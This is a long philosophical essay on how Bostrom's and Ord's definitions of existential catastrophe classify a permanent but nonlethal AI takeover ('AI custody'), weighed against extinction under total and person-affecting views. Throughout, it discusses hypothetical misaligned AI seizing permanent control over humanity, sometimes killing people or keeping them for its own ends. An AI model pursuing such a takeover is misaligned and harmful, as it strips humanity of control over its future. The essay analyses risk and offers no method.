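# Existential catastrophe as lost potential: how the definition shapes estimates and priorities for AI risk

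## Extinction, survival under AI rule, and two ways to value them

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord use the term "existential catastrophe" for an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Potential here means the good futures still open to humanity and its descendants. An existential risk is a risk of such an event, and writers on the subject count advanced artificial intelligence among the main sources. Because the definition is based on potential, it includes some futures in which everyone survives. How bad those futures are depends on whether lives that never begin count as losses, which moral philosophers dispute.

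Suppose a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, takes permanent control of the world and kills no one. The roughly eight billion people alive today keep their homes, eat well, get good medical care and have children if they like, but they and their descendants have no say over humanity's future. We can call this outcome AI custody and compare it with a takeover by an equally powerful AI that kills everyone within a week.

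Some people who write about AI expect something like custody. A forum essay, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, describes it as a likely outcome if AI development stays on its current course and soon leads to artificial general intelligence. (Disempowerment is humanity's loss of control over its future, whether or not people die.) Giving everyone a decent life would take relatively few resources, so an AI that cared even slightly about human welfare might do it. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, adds that other powerful entities might compensate the AI for sparing people. But it also says an AI might kill many people because that could make a takeover easier, or because it wants them dead. A commenter on another forum post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50% than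 99%. These are all guesses about the motives of a system nobody has built, but custody is plausible enough that it matters how a definition classifies it.

### Why one term covers both

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that writers extended the concept beyond extinction because several other outcomes worry them about as much. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds a technological civilization, or advanced technology might let an oppressive regime rule the whole world permanently. A natural way to include such cases is to count any event that is nearly as bad as extinction, or worse.

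Most of the badness in that benchmark comes from the future that extinction cuts off, which could be far larger than the present. Custody can cut off most of that future too. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accordingly describes the failures that people survive as of "comparable seriousness" to extinction.

Someone alive today might find that strange. Under the AI that kills everyone, she has days to live, whereas under the custodian she and her children grow old. She may hate living under a ruler she cannot remove, but she would still choose it over extinction. Her judgment differs from the benchmark's because she is counting different people.

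### Whose lives count

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Greaves's *Population axiology* surveys the theories that compare outcomes containing different numbers of people, or different people altogether. Any comparison with extinction requires such a theory.

On an impersonal view, a good life adds the same value whether or not the person already exists and whenever the life takes place. Bostrom assumes this, and also that value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He does not argue for either assumption, and he notes that one could relax them. The standard theory of this kind is the total view, or totalism, which ranks outcomes by total well-being, summed over everyone who ever lives. Philosophers also call some quite different theories "impersonal". One is the average view, which ranks outcomes by average well-being. Greaves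 and Ord point out that on this view the continuation of humanity is a matter of relative indifference, other things being equal. Ignoring who already exists is therefore not enough to give the future enormous weight, which comes from adding lives up.

A well-known objection to the total view is that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population, however well off, there is a better, sufficiently large one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. The view also attaches no value to who is in charge, so a totalist would have little objection to an AI ruling over a galaxy full of happy people. Greaves observes that even an AI that wiped out humanity need not have caused an existential catastrophe if it went on to create large numbers of other beings with high well-being.

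A person-affecting view counts only gains and losses to particular people. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson to express the intuition behind it: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, a person who never comes to exist has lost nothing.

Person-affecting views differ on whom they count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a broad version, on which an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. Greaves distinguishes narrower versions. Presentists count people who exist now, actualists count everyone who ever actually exists, and necessitarians count those who will exist whichever option the decision-maker takes. Here, "person-affecting" means counting people alive now, as it does in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). When extinction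 is one of the options, necessitarians count almost the same people as presentists, because nobody born after the takeover exists in every outcome.

This narrow sense works poorly as a complete theory of value. Greaves finds few if any serious defenders of presentism, and she gives a case that shows why. If two futures each have an entirely new population, one living in bliss and the other in hell, a presentist has to rank them as equally good. The same problem arises under custody, where an AI that looked after today's people and tormented their future grandchildren would rate as highly as one that was kind to both. The narrow sense is more useful as a measure of what people now living stand to gain or lose, and the objection matters less for that purpose.

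A person-affecting view does not make extinction harmless either, because the deaths of eight billion existing people are reason enough to object to it. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer defends a view of this family and accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction. He denies only that the happiness of possible future people is a source of that pressure.

### The two rankings in numbers

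A rough calculation in life-years (one life-year is one year of one person's life) shows how far apart the two views are. Bostrom (2026) puts the average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom (2013) supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years, and gives 10³⁴ life-years as one lower bound for biological humans who spread through the accessible universe. The calculation assumes that the custodian holds the population at eight billion for as long as Earth lasts, that neither AI creates anything else of value, and that every year of life is equally good.

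| Outcome | Life-years of people alive now | Life-years of everyone who lives from now on |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| AI custody | 8 billion × 40 = 320 billion | 8 billion × 1 billion = 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Good future | 8 billion × 40 = 320 billion | at least 10³⁴ |

If we count only people alive now, survival under AI rule is as good as the good future, and extinction is the only disaster. On the total view, survival under AI rule is still better than extinction, but it has less than a quadrillionth of the value of the good future. The difference between survival under AI rule and extinction is therefore tiny compared with what is lost in either case.

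Both results depend on their assumptions, and on the total view the most important assumption is space settlement. Bostrom's most conservative estimate leaves space out and assumes one billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or 10¹⁸ life-years. A custodian that kept eight billion people alive for the same period would produce eight times as many. So if custody is comfortable and lasts, a totalist can call it a catastrophe only by counting the lives that space settlement would have added, or by assuming that lives in freedom would be much better. If the AI allowed no more children, the loss would be catastrophic even on the Earth-only estimate.

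On the person-affecting view, a year without power may be worth less than a free one, but even if powerlessness halved the value of each year, custody would preserve the equivalent of 160 billion life-years and extinction none. The possibility of very long lives weakens this contrast more. Bostrom argues that with mature technology people could have potentially unlimited life spans, and that how much life each person had available would depend on the physical resources they controlled. If a good future offered people alive today many thousands of years and the custodian gave them only the usual 40 more, they would lose nearly everything they could have had, and custody would be nearly as bad as extinction on this view too.

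### Classification, probability and priority

People often conflate three separate questions when they argue about existential risk from AI: which events a definition includes (classification), how likely those events are (probability), and how much it is worth to prevent them (priority).

An analyst might give a 10% chance to an AI takeover that kills everyone, 20% to custody and 70% to a good future. In a survey, she would put the probability of human extinction from AI at 10%, but the probability of existential catastrophe at 30% if she follows Bostrom and counts custody. Both answers come from the same forecast of what AI will do.

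Writers on AI differ on whether to count extinction as a form of disempowerment. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will lead to humanity's permanent disempowerment by 2100 and gives extinction as one example. *Levels of Doom*, a forum post, lists disempowerment and extinction as separate levels below a very good future. A percentage for Dung's outcome therefore covers more than a percentage for extinction alone, and readers who compare the two may mistake this difference in scope for a disagreement about AI.

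Priorities can differ even when the classification and probabilities of outcomes stay the same. Suppose the analyst can fund one of two projects. The first would move one percentage point of probability from extinction to custody, and the second would move one percentage point from custody to the good future. By the figures in the table, people alive now gain 3.2 billion life-years in expectation from the first project and nothing from the second. On the total view, both projects do some good, but the second is worth over a quadrillion times as much as the first.

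Bostrom writes that individual mortality risks stand out when one considers existing people, and that existential risks become a central concern when one includes all possible future generations. In the forum introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he goes further and describes the second, impersonal perspective as "xrisk-minimization".

EJT (2024) argues in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* that if such views are true, effective altruists, who try to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, are probably spending far too much on existential risk, because one supposed major benefit of that work is the happy people it allows to exist. How much they are overspending would depend on the chance that AI kills people already alive, which the argument leaves open. EJT's claim is only about how much priority existential risk should get, so the analyst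 could accept it in full, keep Bostrom's definition, and still report 30%.

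## Bostrom's definition: lost potential as the equal of extinction

Bostrom has published two versions of his definition of existential risk. *Existential Risks* (2002) calls a risk existential if an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 paper defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction" of such life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

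The new words are "premature" and "desirable". A civilization has not gone extinct prematurely if it achieves much of what it could and dies out only when the universe runs short of usable energy. Bostrom calls such an ending an existential success. "Desirable", which in 2002 had appeared only in the description of one class of catastrophe, narrows which potential counts.

Bostrom also changed his view of extinction, or at least his wording. In 2002 he wrote that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's voluntary extinction should not count as an existential disaster. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction as one, including any that some theories of value would rate as fairly benign, and said that badness is not part of the definition.

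Both versions of the definition include the clause about potential, but Bostrom explains it more simply in the 2002 paper. He sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and calls only the worst harms "terminal". A terminal harm either kills its victims or cripples them permanently, so that they can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. His examples for one person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. An existential risk is a terminal risk to humankind as a whole. AI custody resembles the prison sentence, though a prisoner may still prefer prison to execution, and classing both as terminal does not establish which is worse.

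*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, calls Bostrom's broad definition idiosyncratic because other writers more often use the term for scenarios in which our species dies out. Custody is not an existential catastrophe in that narrower sense.

### From assumptions about value to "comparable seriousness"

Future generations play a modest part in Bostrom's 2002 argument. He says that counting their welfare increases the harm of an existential disaster by a further factor, whose size depends on how much we discount future benefits. His 2013 framework includes future generations from the start. He reasons that a risk is a prospect somebody evaluates negatively, so judging its seriousness requires a standard of evaluation. An adviser to a single decision-maker might use that person's preferences, but Bostrom wants to set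 priorities for society, so he uses an ethical standard. He adopts the additive, impersonal valuation described earlier and further assumes that lives usually have significant positive value.

If lives had no positive value, an empty future would be no loss, and if value did not add up, a vast future might be worth little more than a small one. Treating lives alike whenever they occur rules out discounting future lives. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to 10¹⁸ life-years, but a discount rate of 1% a year would shrink that to the equivalent of 10¹¹, because everything beyond the first few centuries would count for almost nothing. Because it does not matter whether a person already exists, the losses include people who never come to exist.

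Bostrom describes a risk's seriousness by its probability, scope and severity. Scope is the size of the population at risk, from one person up to all or almost all future generations ("pan-generational"). Severity runs from barely noticeable harms, through "endurable" ones that do significant damage without ruining people's quality of life, to "crushing" ones that cause death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Existential risks are those with at least crushing severity and at least pan-generational scope. Bostrom holds that stagnation and the other failures that people survive meet both conditions, as extinction does, and concludes that they are "of comparable seriousness".

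Comfortable custody is hard to place on Bostrom's scales of scope and severity. Nobody dies, and people live well under the AI, so the harm to them is endurable unless powerlessness is enough to ruin a life. The harm becomes crushing if we also count the people who would have lived if humanity had settled other planets, since they get no life at all. Almost everyone in the population at risk is then someone who will never exist. A person who does not count such people can therefore accept Bostrom's scales and still deny that comfortable custody belongs in the same category as extinction.

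The size of the loss depends on what would otherwise have happened. Bostrom borrows here from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. If the good future would contain 10³⁴ life-years, extinction and custody both lose nearly all of them, and in that sense the two are comparable.

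In *Is existential risk a useless category?*, a forum discussion of a paper on the concept, one commenter objects to calling the difference between two scenarios "negligible" on total utilitarianism. The commenter writes that it may be negligible next to the difference between either scenario and utopia without being negligible in absolute terms. On the assumptions used earlier, custody contains 8 × 10¹⁸ more life-years than extinction. That is small beside 10³⁴, but it is 25 million times the remaining life-years of everyone now alive. A totalist choosing between the two would have an overwhelming reason to choose custody.

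### The four classes, and where custody falls

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes using what he calls technological maturity. A civilization is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible.

| Class | What happens | Forms it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An engineered virus |
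| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A collapse without recovery, a plateau, or endless cycles of collapse and recovery |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed | Mature technology that nobody puts to good use, or a good start that is bound to decay |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | Conquest by hostile extraterrestrials |

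In this table, "humanity" is Bostrom's term for all Earth-originating intelligent life, not just *Homo sapiens*. He counts as intelligent any life that can develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He does not want humanity to count as extinct merely because our descendants have changed too much to belong to our species.

Under Bostrom's broad sense of "humanity", an AI that killed every human being and went on to build an advanced civilization might count as Earth-originating intelligent life. Humanity would then have reached maturity, and the event would be classed as flawed realization rather than extinction. That class can also include an outcome in which an AI keeps everyone comfortable. One of Bostrom's own examples of flawed realization is a world in which machines without consciousness replace biological minds, leaving great wealth and nobody to enjoy it.

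In 2002, Bostrom gave his classes of existential risk names adapted from T. S. Eliot. Crunches, in which human life continues but never develops into a society of technologically enhanced beings, roughly correspond to permanent stagnation. Shrieks, in which such a society arises but achieves very little of what was possible and desirable, roughly correspond to flawed realization. In a footnote, he considered a case close to custody, in which a badly programmed superintelligence held humanity back indefinitely. He classed this as a shriek, unless the superintelligence was itself too limited to count as an advanced successor to humanity.

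The 2013 classes lead to much the same answer. In another footnote, Bostrom says that a superintelligent machine civilization counts as mature if it could quickly invent the relevant technologies, whether or not it uses them. A powerful custodian meets that condition. Its rule is permanent, so nobody can correct the flaw later, as "irremediably" requires. "Dismally" means that the world realizes only a small part of the value it could otherwise have had. Whether custody fits that word depends on what the alternative was worth, and the impersonal and person-affecting views differ on this.

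An AI custodian too weak to develop mature technology would be easier to classify than a powerful one. If it held power and stopped anyone else from developing that technology, the result would be permanent stagnation, specifically a plateau. Under Bostrom's definition, that is an existential catastrophe whatever one thinks about unborn people.

### A hundred million lives from a tiny cut in risk

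To show how much is at stake, Bostrom begins with his conservative Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁸ life-years. At about a hundred years a life, that makes at least 10¹⁶ future lives. He then imagines reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ lives = 10⁸ lives

That reduction in risk is worth a hundred million lives in expectation. Another of Bostrom's estimates assumes that most future minds will run on computers and allows for at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, he writes, reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His own figures give 10³⁰, so he understates the result by a factor of ten billion.

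The Earth-only sum applies to extinction and not to comfortable custody, which, as we saw earlier, could preserve more life than the sum includes.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts the total view for the sake of argument but objects to the arithmetic. Humanity faces existential risk in every century and has to survive every one for the 10¹⁶ lives to exist. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of a catastrophe at some point in N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ has to be a reduction in this cumulative risk, because otherwise it would not raise the chance of the whole future by 10⁻⁸.

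A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long at a constant level of risk, the risk per century could be no more than about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad prints 1.6, but the equation gives about 1.8.) Many people who worry about existential risk put the figure for this century at 15 to 20%. The "mere" millionth of a percentage point would thus require the risk to be about a hundred thousand times lower than they think it is, and to stay that low for a billion years. Thorstad adds that people today can do something about the risk in their own century but probably very little about the risk a million centuries from now.

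Thorstad calls Bostrom's claim misleading, though not strictly false. The following table illustrates how misleading it might be. It keeps Bostrom's one billion people and hundred-year lives, lowers the risk in this century alone by 10⁻⁸, and varies the risk in every later century. As in Thorstad's model, a century's lives count only if humanity survives to its end.

| Risk in each later century | Centuries humanity can expect if it survives this one, including this one | Lives gained from the reduction |
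|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 50 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 million | about 10 million |
| None | 10 million | 100 million |

Bostrom's figure of a hundred million appears only in the bottom row. His calculation therefore depends on the risk falling to almost nothing after the present dangerous period. Thorstad calls this assumption the Time of Perils Hypothesis and mostly sets it aside.

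Bostrom gives reasons to expect that existential risk will eventually become very low. Once humanity has many self-sustaining space colonies, a disaster on one planet cannot destroy it. A mature civilization will also have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advice about the remaining dangers. These reasons are sensible, but they fit poorly with the Earth-only estimate, which leaves out space colonies and software minds. That estimate assumes that a billion people stay on one planet for a billion years at almost no risk, which is hardly conservative.

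The gap between the two valuations also depends on the length of the future. If the population stayed at eight billion and the later risk was 20% per century, the same reduction would gain 400 lives on the total view, or save 80 if we count only people alive now. The first figure is five times the second, whereas Bostrom's hundred million is more than a million times 80. If humanity can expect a shorter future, a custodian has less to take away, so the deaths of eight billion people weigh more in a comparison between custody and extinction.

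Risks from other sources also reduce a project's value. Thorstad illustrates this with a widely cited model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which $250 billion of spending lowers the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its initial level. In one version of the model, each life-year saved costs $18 to $50. When Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000, because people saved from a pandemic may soon die of something else. If the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises further, to $35,000 to $100,000. His benchmark for good global health charities is about $100. With a total risk of 1% per century, by contrast, the original cost hardly changes. In this model, the higher someone thinks the total risk is, the less she should expect to gain by removing any single risk.

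Thorstad models only extinction. He gives two reasons for this, that non-extinction catastrophes complicate the mathematics and that, on many views, little value may remain after one. Totalists make the second point about custody, so Thorstad's objection to the size of the sum does not help someone who wants to separate custody from extinction on other grounds.

### Maxipok and the futures in between

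Bostrom uses these magnitudes to derive a rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He had proposed the same rule in 2002 for people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole, and the 2013 version specifies that this concern is impersonal. He calls the rule at best a prima facie suggestion and accepts that there are other moral ends. Its purpose is to help people set priorities, since altruism is scarce and easily directed to projects that feel good but achieve little.

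Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some existential risk will always remain. For example, a disturbance in the vacuum of space that began in a distant galaxy could destroy us at any moment. Maximin would therefore have us choose whatever is best assuming we are about to die, which Bostrom says would mean we should all start partying.

Maxipok treats custody more crudely than does the total view it is meant to approximate. The project described earlier, which moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to custody, leaves the probability of an OK outcome unchanged, so maxipok gives no reason to fund it. Yet the project does some good on the total view and a great deal for people alive now. Maxipok works as an approximation only if the differences among catastrophes, and among OK outcomes, are small enough to ignore.

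MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, concentrate on the differences among OK outcomes. They split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript x marks the action, and b marks a baseline in which one simply wastes one's time or money. With the value of a catastrophe set at zero, the gain from the action is

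(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the value of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the value of making the surviving future better. Maxipok is based only on the first.

They give a case in which this goes wrong. Terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would lower the risk of that from 1% to zero. It would also entrench authoritarian rule and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilization lasts. If a good future is worth 1, the government gains 0.01 through safety and loses 0.05 through the damage it does, for a net loss of 0.04. Maxipok recommends it anyway. (If the government removed a 20% risk at the same price, it would be a good bargain, so the case depends on how the lasting damage compares with the danger.)

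One could defend maxipok by arguing that such cases hardly ever arise. This defense relies on a claim MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, which holds that possible futures cluster near zero value or near some very high value, and that nothing we do can put us in between. They quote Bostrom, who thought the concept of existential catastrophe worked best where the likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad.

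He suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would move towards the best course over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it. An AI custodian with fixed goals would be another such ruler. They also consider whether value has a low upper limit, so that almost any decent civilization comes close to it. They answer that badness seems to have no such limit, so bad futures would still vary widely in how bad they are.

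The defence they find hardest to dismiss is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use, though they remain agnostic about this. If it were true, the category of existential catastrophe would be uncomfortably large. A free and happy humanity that spread across the galaxy without finding the best use of its resources would have achieved perhaps a thousandth of what it could, and so would count as flawed realization, as custody does.

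Their main argument against Dichotomy is that different groups may divide the resources of space among themselves. Some groups would use their share very well and others badly, so the total value could fall anywhere in between. The division might last, because a star system may be easy to defend across interstellar distances. Similarly, an AI that took over might leave people one planet, a tenth of the reachable stars, or half of them. Somewhere along that range the outcome stops being a flawed realization. Bostrom sets the limit only as "a small part" of the attainable value, which leaves that point unclear, yet maxipok gives full credit to outcomes beyond it and none to those that fall short.

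The argument also depends on whether present choices can change the distant future in any way short of catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi think they can, because advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves and checking the copies against the original. They think such a permanent settlement is at least as likely this century as extinction. They want people who care about the long term to work on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, such as who controls powerful AI and what rights digital minds have.

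One reader of the paper's forum summary replied that a heuristic cannot be false. This reader argued that maxipok should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might follow, which a few counterexamples cannot settle. The same reader proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent arrangements that move us away from the best futures may leave less than a tenth of those futures' value. Preventing such arrangements would then already count as reducing existential risk. Another reader pointed out that rival governments can agree not to end the world much more easily than they can agree on which values to make permanent. A third argued that if a very large number of groups divided space, their successes and failures would average out, so most surviving futures would be about equally good.

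These replies give a fair amount of support to maxipok as a guide for busy people. Bostrom did present it as a rule of thumb, and the world government case uses numbers chosen to make it fail. But he also wrote that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone with an impersonal concern for humanity, and in an earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste", he told utilitarians to make it priority "number one, two, three and four". Showing that maxipok often gives good advice is not enough to justify those stronger claims. A reader's comment under Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short version of the same argument, raises a more practical problem. People who want to reduce the risk from AI disagree about whether to slow its development or to continue and solve alignment before less careful developers build something dangerous. They cannot settle this using maxipok or the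 broader rule that MacAskill and Assadi prefer.

### Does the definition require the impersonal view?

Maxipok is explicitly for people with an impersonal concern, but the definition of existential risk has no such restriction. Bostrom notes that he defines extinction and permanent stagnation by purely descriptive criteria, so a totalist and someone who counts only people alive now can agree about whether humanity has died out or stopped short of technological maturity. Only flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a value judgement. He also says that it is "on no account a conceptual truth" that existential catastrophes are bad, since one of them might prevent a worse one. For example, comfortable custody would be an existential catastrophe, but it would be worth accepting if it prevented otherwise certain extinction.

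In 2002 Bostrom briefly considered a person-affecting reading of "desirable". Perhaps, he wrote, much of what we want from an advanced future is that it should contain as many as possible of the people alive today. In that case, a smooth transition to such a future in eighty years would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone now living would die before it came. A footnote adds that the current death rate, which he put at 150,000 people a day, would be part of a potentially existential disaster already under way. He declined to say whether this reading was right. The definition allows it, and it greatly changes which outcomes count as catastrophes. A long, safe delay would count, while comfortable custody might not.

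Bostrom also argues that people with different ethical views have reason to prevent existential catastrophes. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. He mentions people's strong preferences about the future, a democratic majority that would probably, on reflection, favour protection, and a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. He suggests that if killing a small group of people is wrong, killing everyone is presumably wrong too.

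All of these count against extinction, but less clearly against custody. The argument from killing does not apply, because the custodian kills nobody. A democratic majority would surely choose custody over death. An AI ruler would frustrate many of people's preferences, but fewer than death would. Adams's view comes closest to supporting Bostrom's ranking, since the project he describes includes the hope of a more just society, which people without power cannot pursue for themselves. Yet the project also includes art, cultural traditions and the lives of our grandchildren, which could continue under custody. Bostrom allows that the badness of an existential catastrophe may vary substantially between moral theories.

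Bostrom also argues that even a person-affecting view would support his ranking. People might live very long lives as software or with good enough physical repair. How long they lived would depend on resources, and gathering even 1% of the resources within reach would take billions of years, so most of the life that existing people could have would lie in the very distant future. He concludes that someone with a person-affecting view should judge an outcome by its prospects over the remaining lifetime of the universe, not by how good things are just after maturity.

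If he is right, a custodian that gave people only their usual 40 years would preside over a flawed realization on both views.

The argument assumes that people alive now will survive until the technology exists. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" relative to humanity's whole future, but unless people can be preserved, nearly everyone he is trying to include would die during a delay of a century. The argument also assumes that the custodian would withhold long life. A superintelligent AI with mature technology could probably stop people ageing using few of its resources, and one that cared enough to provide good medical care might well do so. If it gave everyone a billion years on Earth, they would lose only what they could have gained beyond that from a share of the stars.

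Finally, a life's value to the person living it must grow roughly in proportion to its length. People do not seem to value their own lives that way. MacAskill and Assadi report from informal polls that people generally would refuse a gamble with equal chances of death and of an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. If the value of each year simply added up, a 50% chance of a billion wonderful years would be far better than 40 ordinary ones. They warn that an aversion to dying may explain the refusals, so the polls are weak evidence against the conclusion that losing the extra years is nearly as bad as being killed.

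Bostrom gives another reason to worry about custody that does not depend on a settled theory of value. He writes that we may be badly mistaken about what matters, so we have reason to preserve our ability to find out and to steer the future accordingly. A custodian removes the ability to steer, however kindly it treats people. This is a good reason to count custody as a grave and permanent loss, even for someone unsure how much unborn people matter. But it does not make custody as bad as extinction, which removes the same ability and also kills everyone.

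Someone who counts only people alive now can therefore use Bostrom's concept without accepting his ranking. She can call extinction and stagnation existential catastrophes, estimate how likely they are, and decide what "desirable" means by her own standard. To rank comfortable custody alongside extinction, she would also have to believe, for instance, that powerlessness nearly ruins a life, or that the custodian would deny people enormous lifespans they would otherwise have enjoyed. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposes a definition based on expected value. That definition would give her less freedom, because applying it even to extinction requires choosing a theory of value first.

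## Ord's definition and his one-in-ten estimate for AI

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is the destruction itself. This definition is shorter than Bostrom's and does not mention intelligent life or desirable development. Ord sorts catastrophes by the kind of world humanity gets locked into: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilization continues in a terrible form "with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia).

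AI custody leaves both people and civilization in place, so it can only be Ord's third form, dystopia. That name is odd if the custody is comfortable. People who eat well and raise families do not live in a terrible world, and their future has little value only compared with the much larger one that humanity lost. Custody therefore fits Ord's general definition better than his description of the third form.

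Ord uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we create, as well as *Homo sapiens*. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and arguments. He also counts what humanity might do for animals, the environment or creatures elsewhere as part of its potential.

This makes an AI's character important. A superintelligence would belong to humanity in Ord's sense if it responded to moral reasons, but not if it pursued a fixed goal and ignored moral argument. If a morally responsive superintelligence took control and built a good future, humanity's potential would survive, even if no human had any say.

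### What the one in ten measures

Ord estimates about a one in ten chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. This is the largest risk on his list, which also gives engineered pandemics one in 30 and natural pandemics one in 10,000. His total for all sources is about one in six. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that this total includes the chance of an unrecoverable dystopia. It also assumes that humanity will make a serious effort to reduce the risks, which Ord thinks would otherwise be about twice as high. A forum post, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, quotes his warning that his estimates should be taken only as the right order of magnitude.

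He explained the figure for AI when Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He multiplies two probabilities:

50% (we create something more intelligent than humanity this century) × 20% (we then lose our potential) = 10%

The 50% matches what he takes to be the typical view of AI experts, and surveys of the public give about the same figure. He bases the 20% on the fact that people trying to align AI with human values find it extremely difficult. Ord argues that developers might finish building even an obviously dangerous system, because countries built nuclear weapons despite the danger and because the developers who go ahead will tend to be those who think the risk is small. He says that, given how uncertain the subject is, someone who said 2% would not be far from his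 view and should do much the same things about the risk.

In the interview, Ord describes the bad outcome as losing "our whole potential", no longer being in charge of our future, or losing control of it "in a negative way". These descriptions are not equivalent, since people might hand control to AI systems that went on to build an excellent future. Ord counts that as a success, so on his account losing control is a catastrophe only if the future also turns out badly by our standards.

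An existential catastrophe, as Ord defines it, need not involve anyone's death. "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk," Ord told Wiblin and colleagues. He said that even an AI that went badly wrong might not kill everyone, because humans may be the most interesting thing within its reach. It might keep them as evidence about how to achieve its goals and ignore what they wanted. That would still be an existential catastrophe because it would radically curtail humanity's future. Ord's example is grimmer than one in which an AI keeps people in comfort, since his survivors exist for the AI's purposes.

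Ord's one in ten therefore includes catastrophes that people survive. To get the probability of extinction from AI, we have to multiply it by the chance that an AI catastrophe of Ord's kind kills everyone. The result is 5% if that chance is one half and 1% if it is one in ten. People could accept Ord's estimate and still hold very different views about how likely AI is to kill us all.

Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe are easy to mistake for estimates of extinction. The show notes by Wiblin and colleagues list "Toby's estimate of unaligned AI causing human extinction" as a topic, though Ord declined to claim that in the interview. They also describe his one in six for all risks combined as humanity's chance of "being extinguished". Cremer and Kemp (2024) complain in *Democratising Risk* that the media repeatedly make this mistake about the total. The error could be large. AI contributes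 more than half of the one in six, so if AI catastrophes almost always left people alive, the chance of extinction from all causes would be less than half that figure.

In a later lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) said that some risks had risen and others had fallen since the book. He pointed to much greater public awareness of the dangers of advanced AI and a shift in government policy towards regulating it. These changes indicate a direction but do not by themselves yield a new number. The structure of the original estimate shows how one might update it. Someone who now thinks smarter-than-human AI is almost certain this century, and who keeps Ord's 20% chance of catastrophe if it is developed, would put the risk at about one in five.

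### Five reasons to care, applied to custody

Ord offers five moral foundations for concern about existential risk, based on the present, the future, the past, virtue and cosmic significance. A person who rejects one can still accept another, so the concern is not supposed to depend on a single theory of value. All five give reasons to prevent extinction, but it is less clear whether they also give reasons to treat custody like extinction.

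The appeal to the present is the simplest. It concerns what a catastrophe does to the people alive at the time, and under comfortable custody all that remains of it is their objection to losing power. (A custodian could also be cruel, and a cruel enough one would be worse for them than death.)

Ord writes that the people of the future may be even less able to protect themselves from the risks we impose than the poorest people today. If our duty to them covers people who never come to exist, this is the impersonal argument again, and custody is about as bad as extinction. But we might owe something only to those who will actually live. In that case, only custody gives later people a grievance, because extinction leaves nobody to have one. Under custody, generation after generation would live under a ruler that we built, though many of them might still be glad to be alive.

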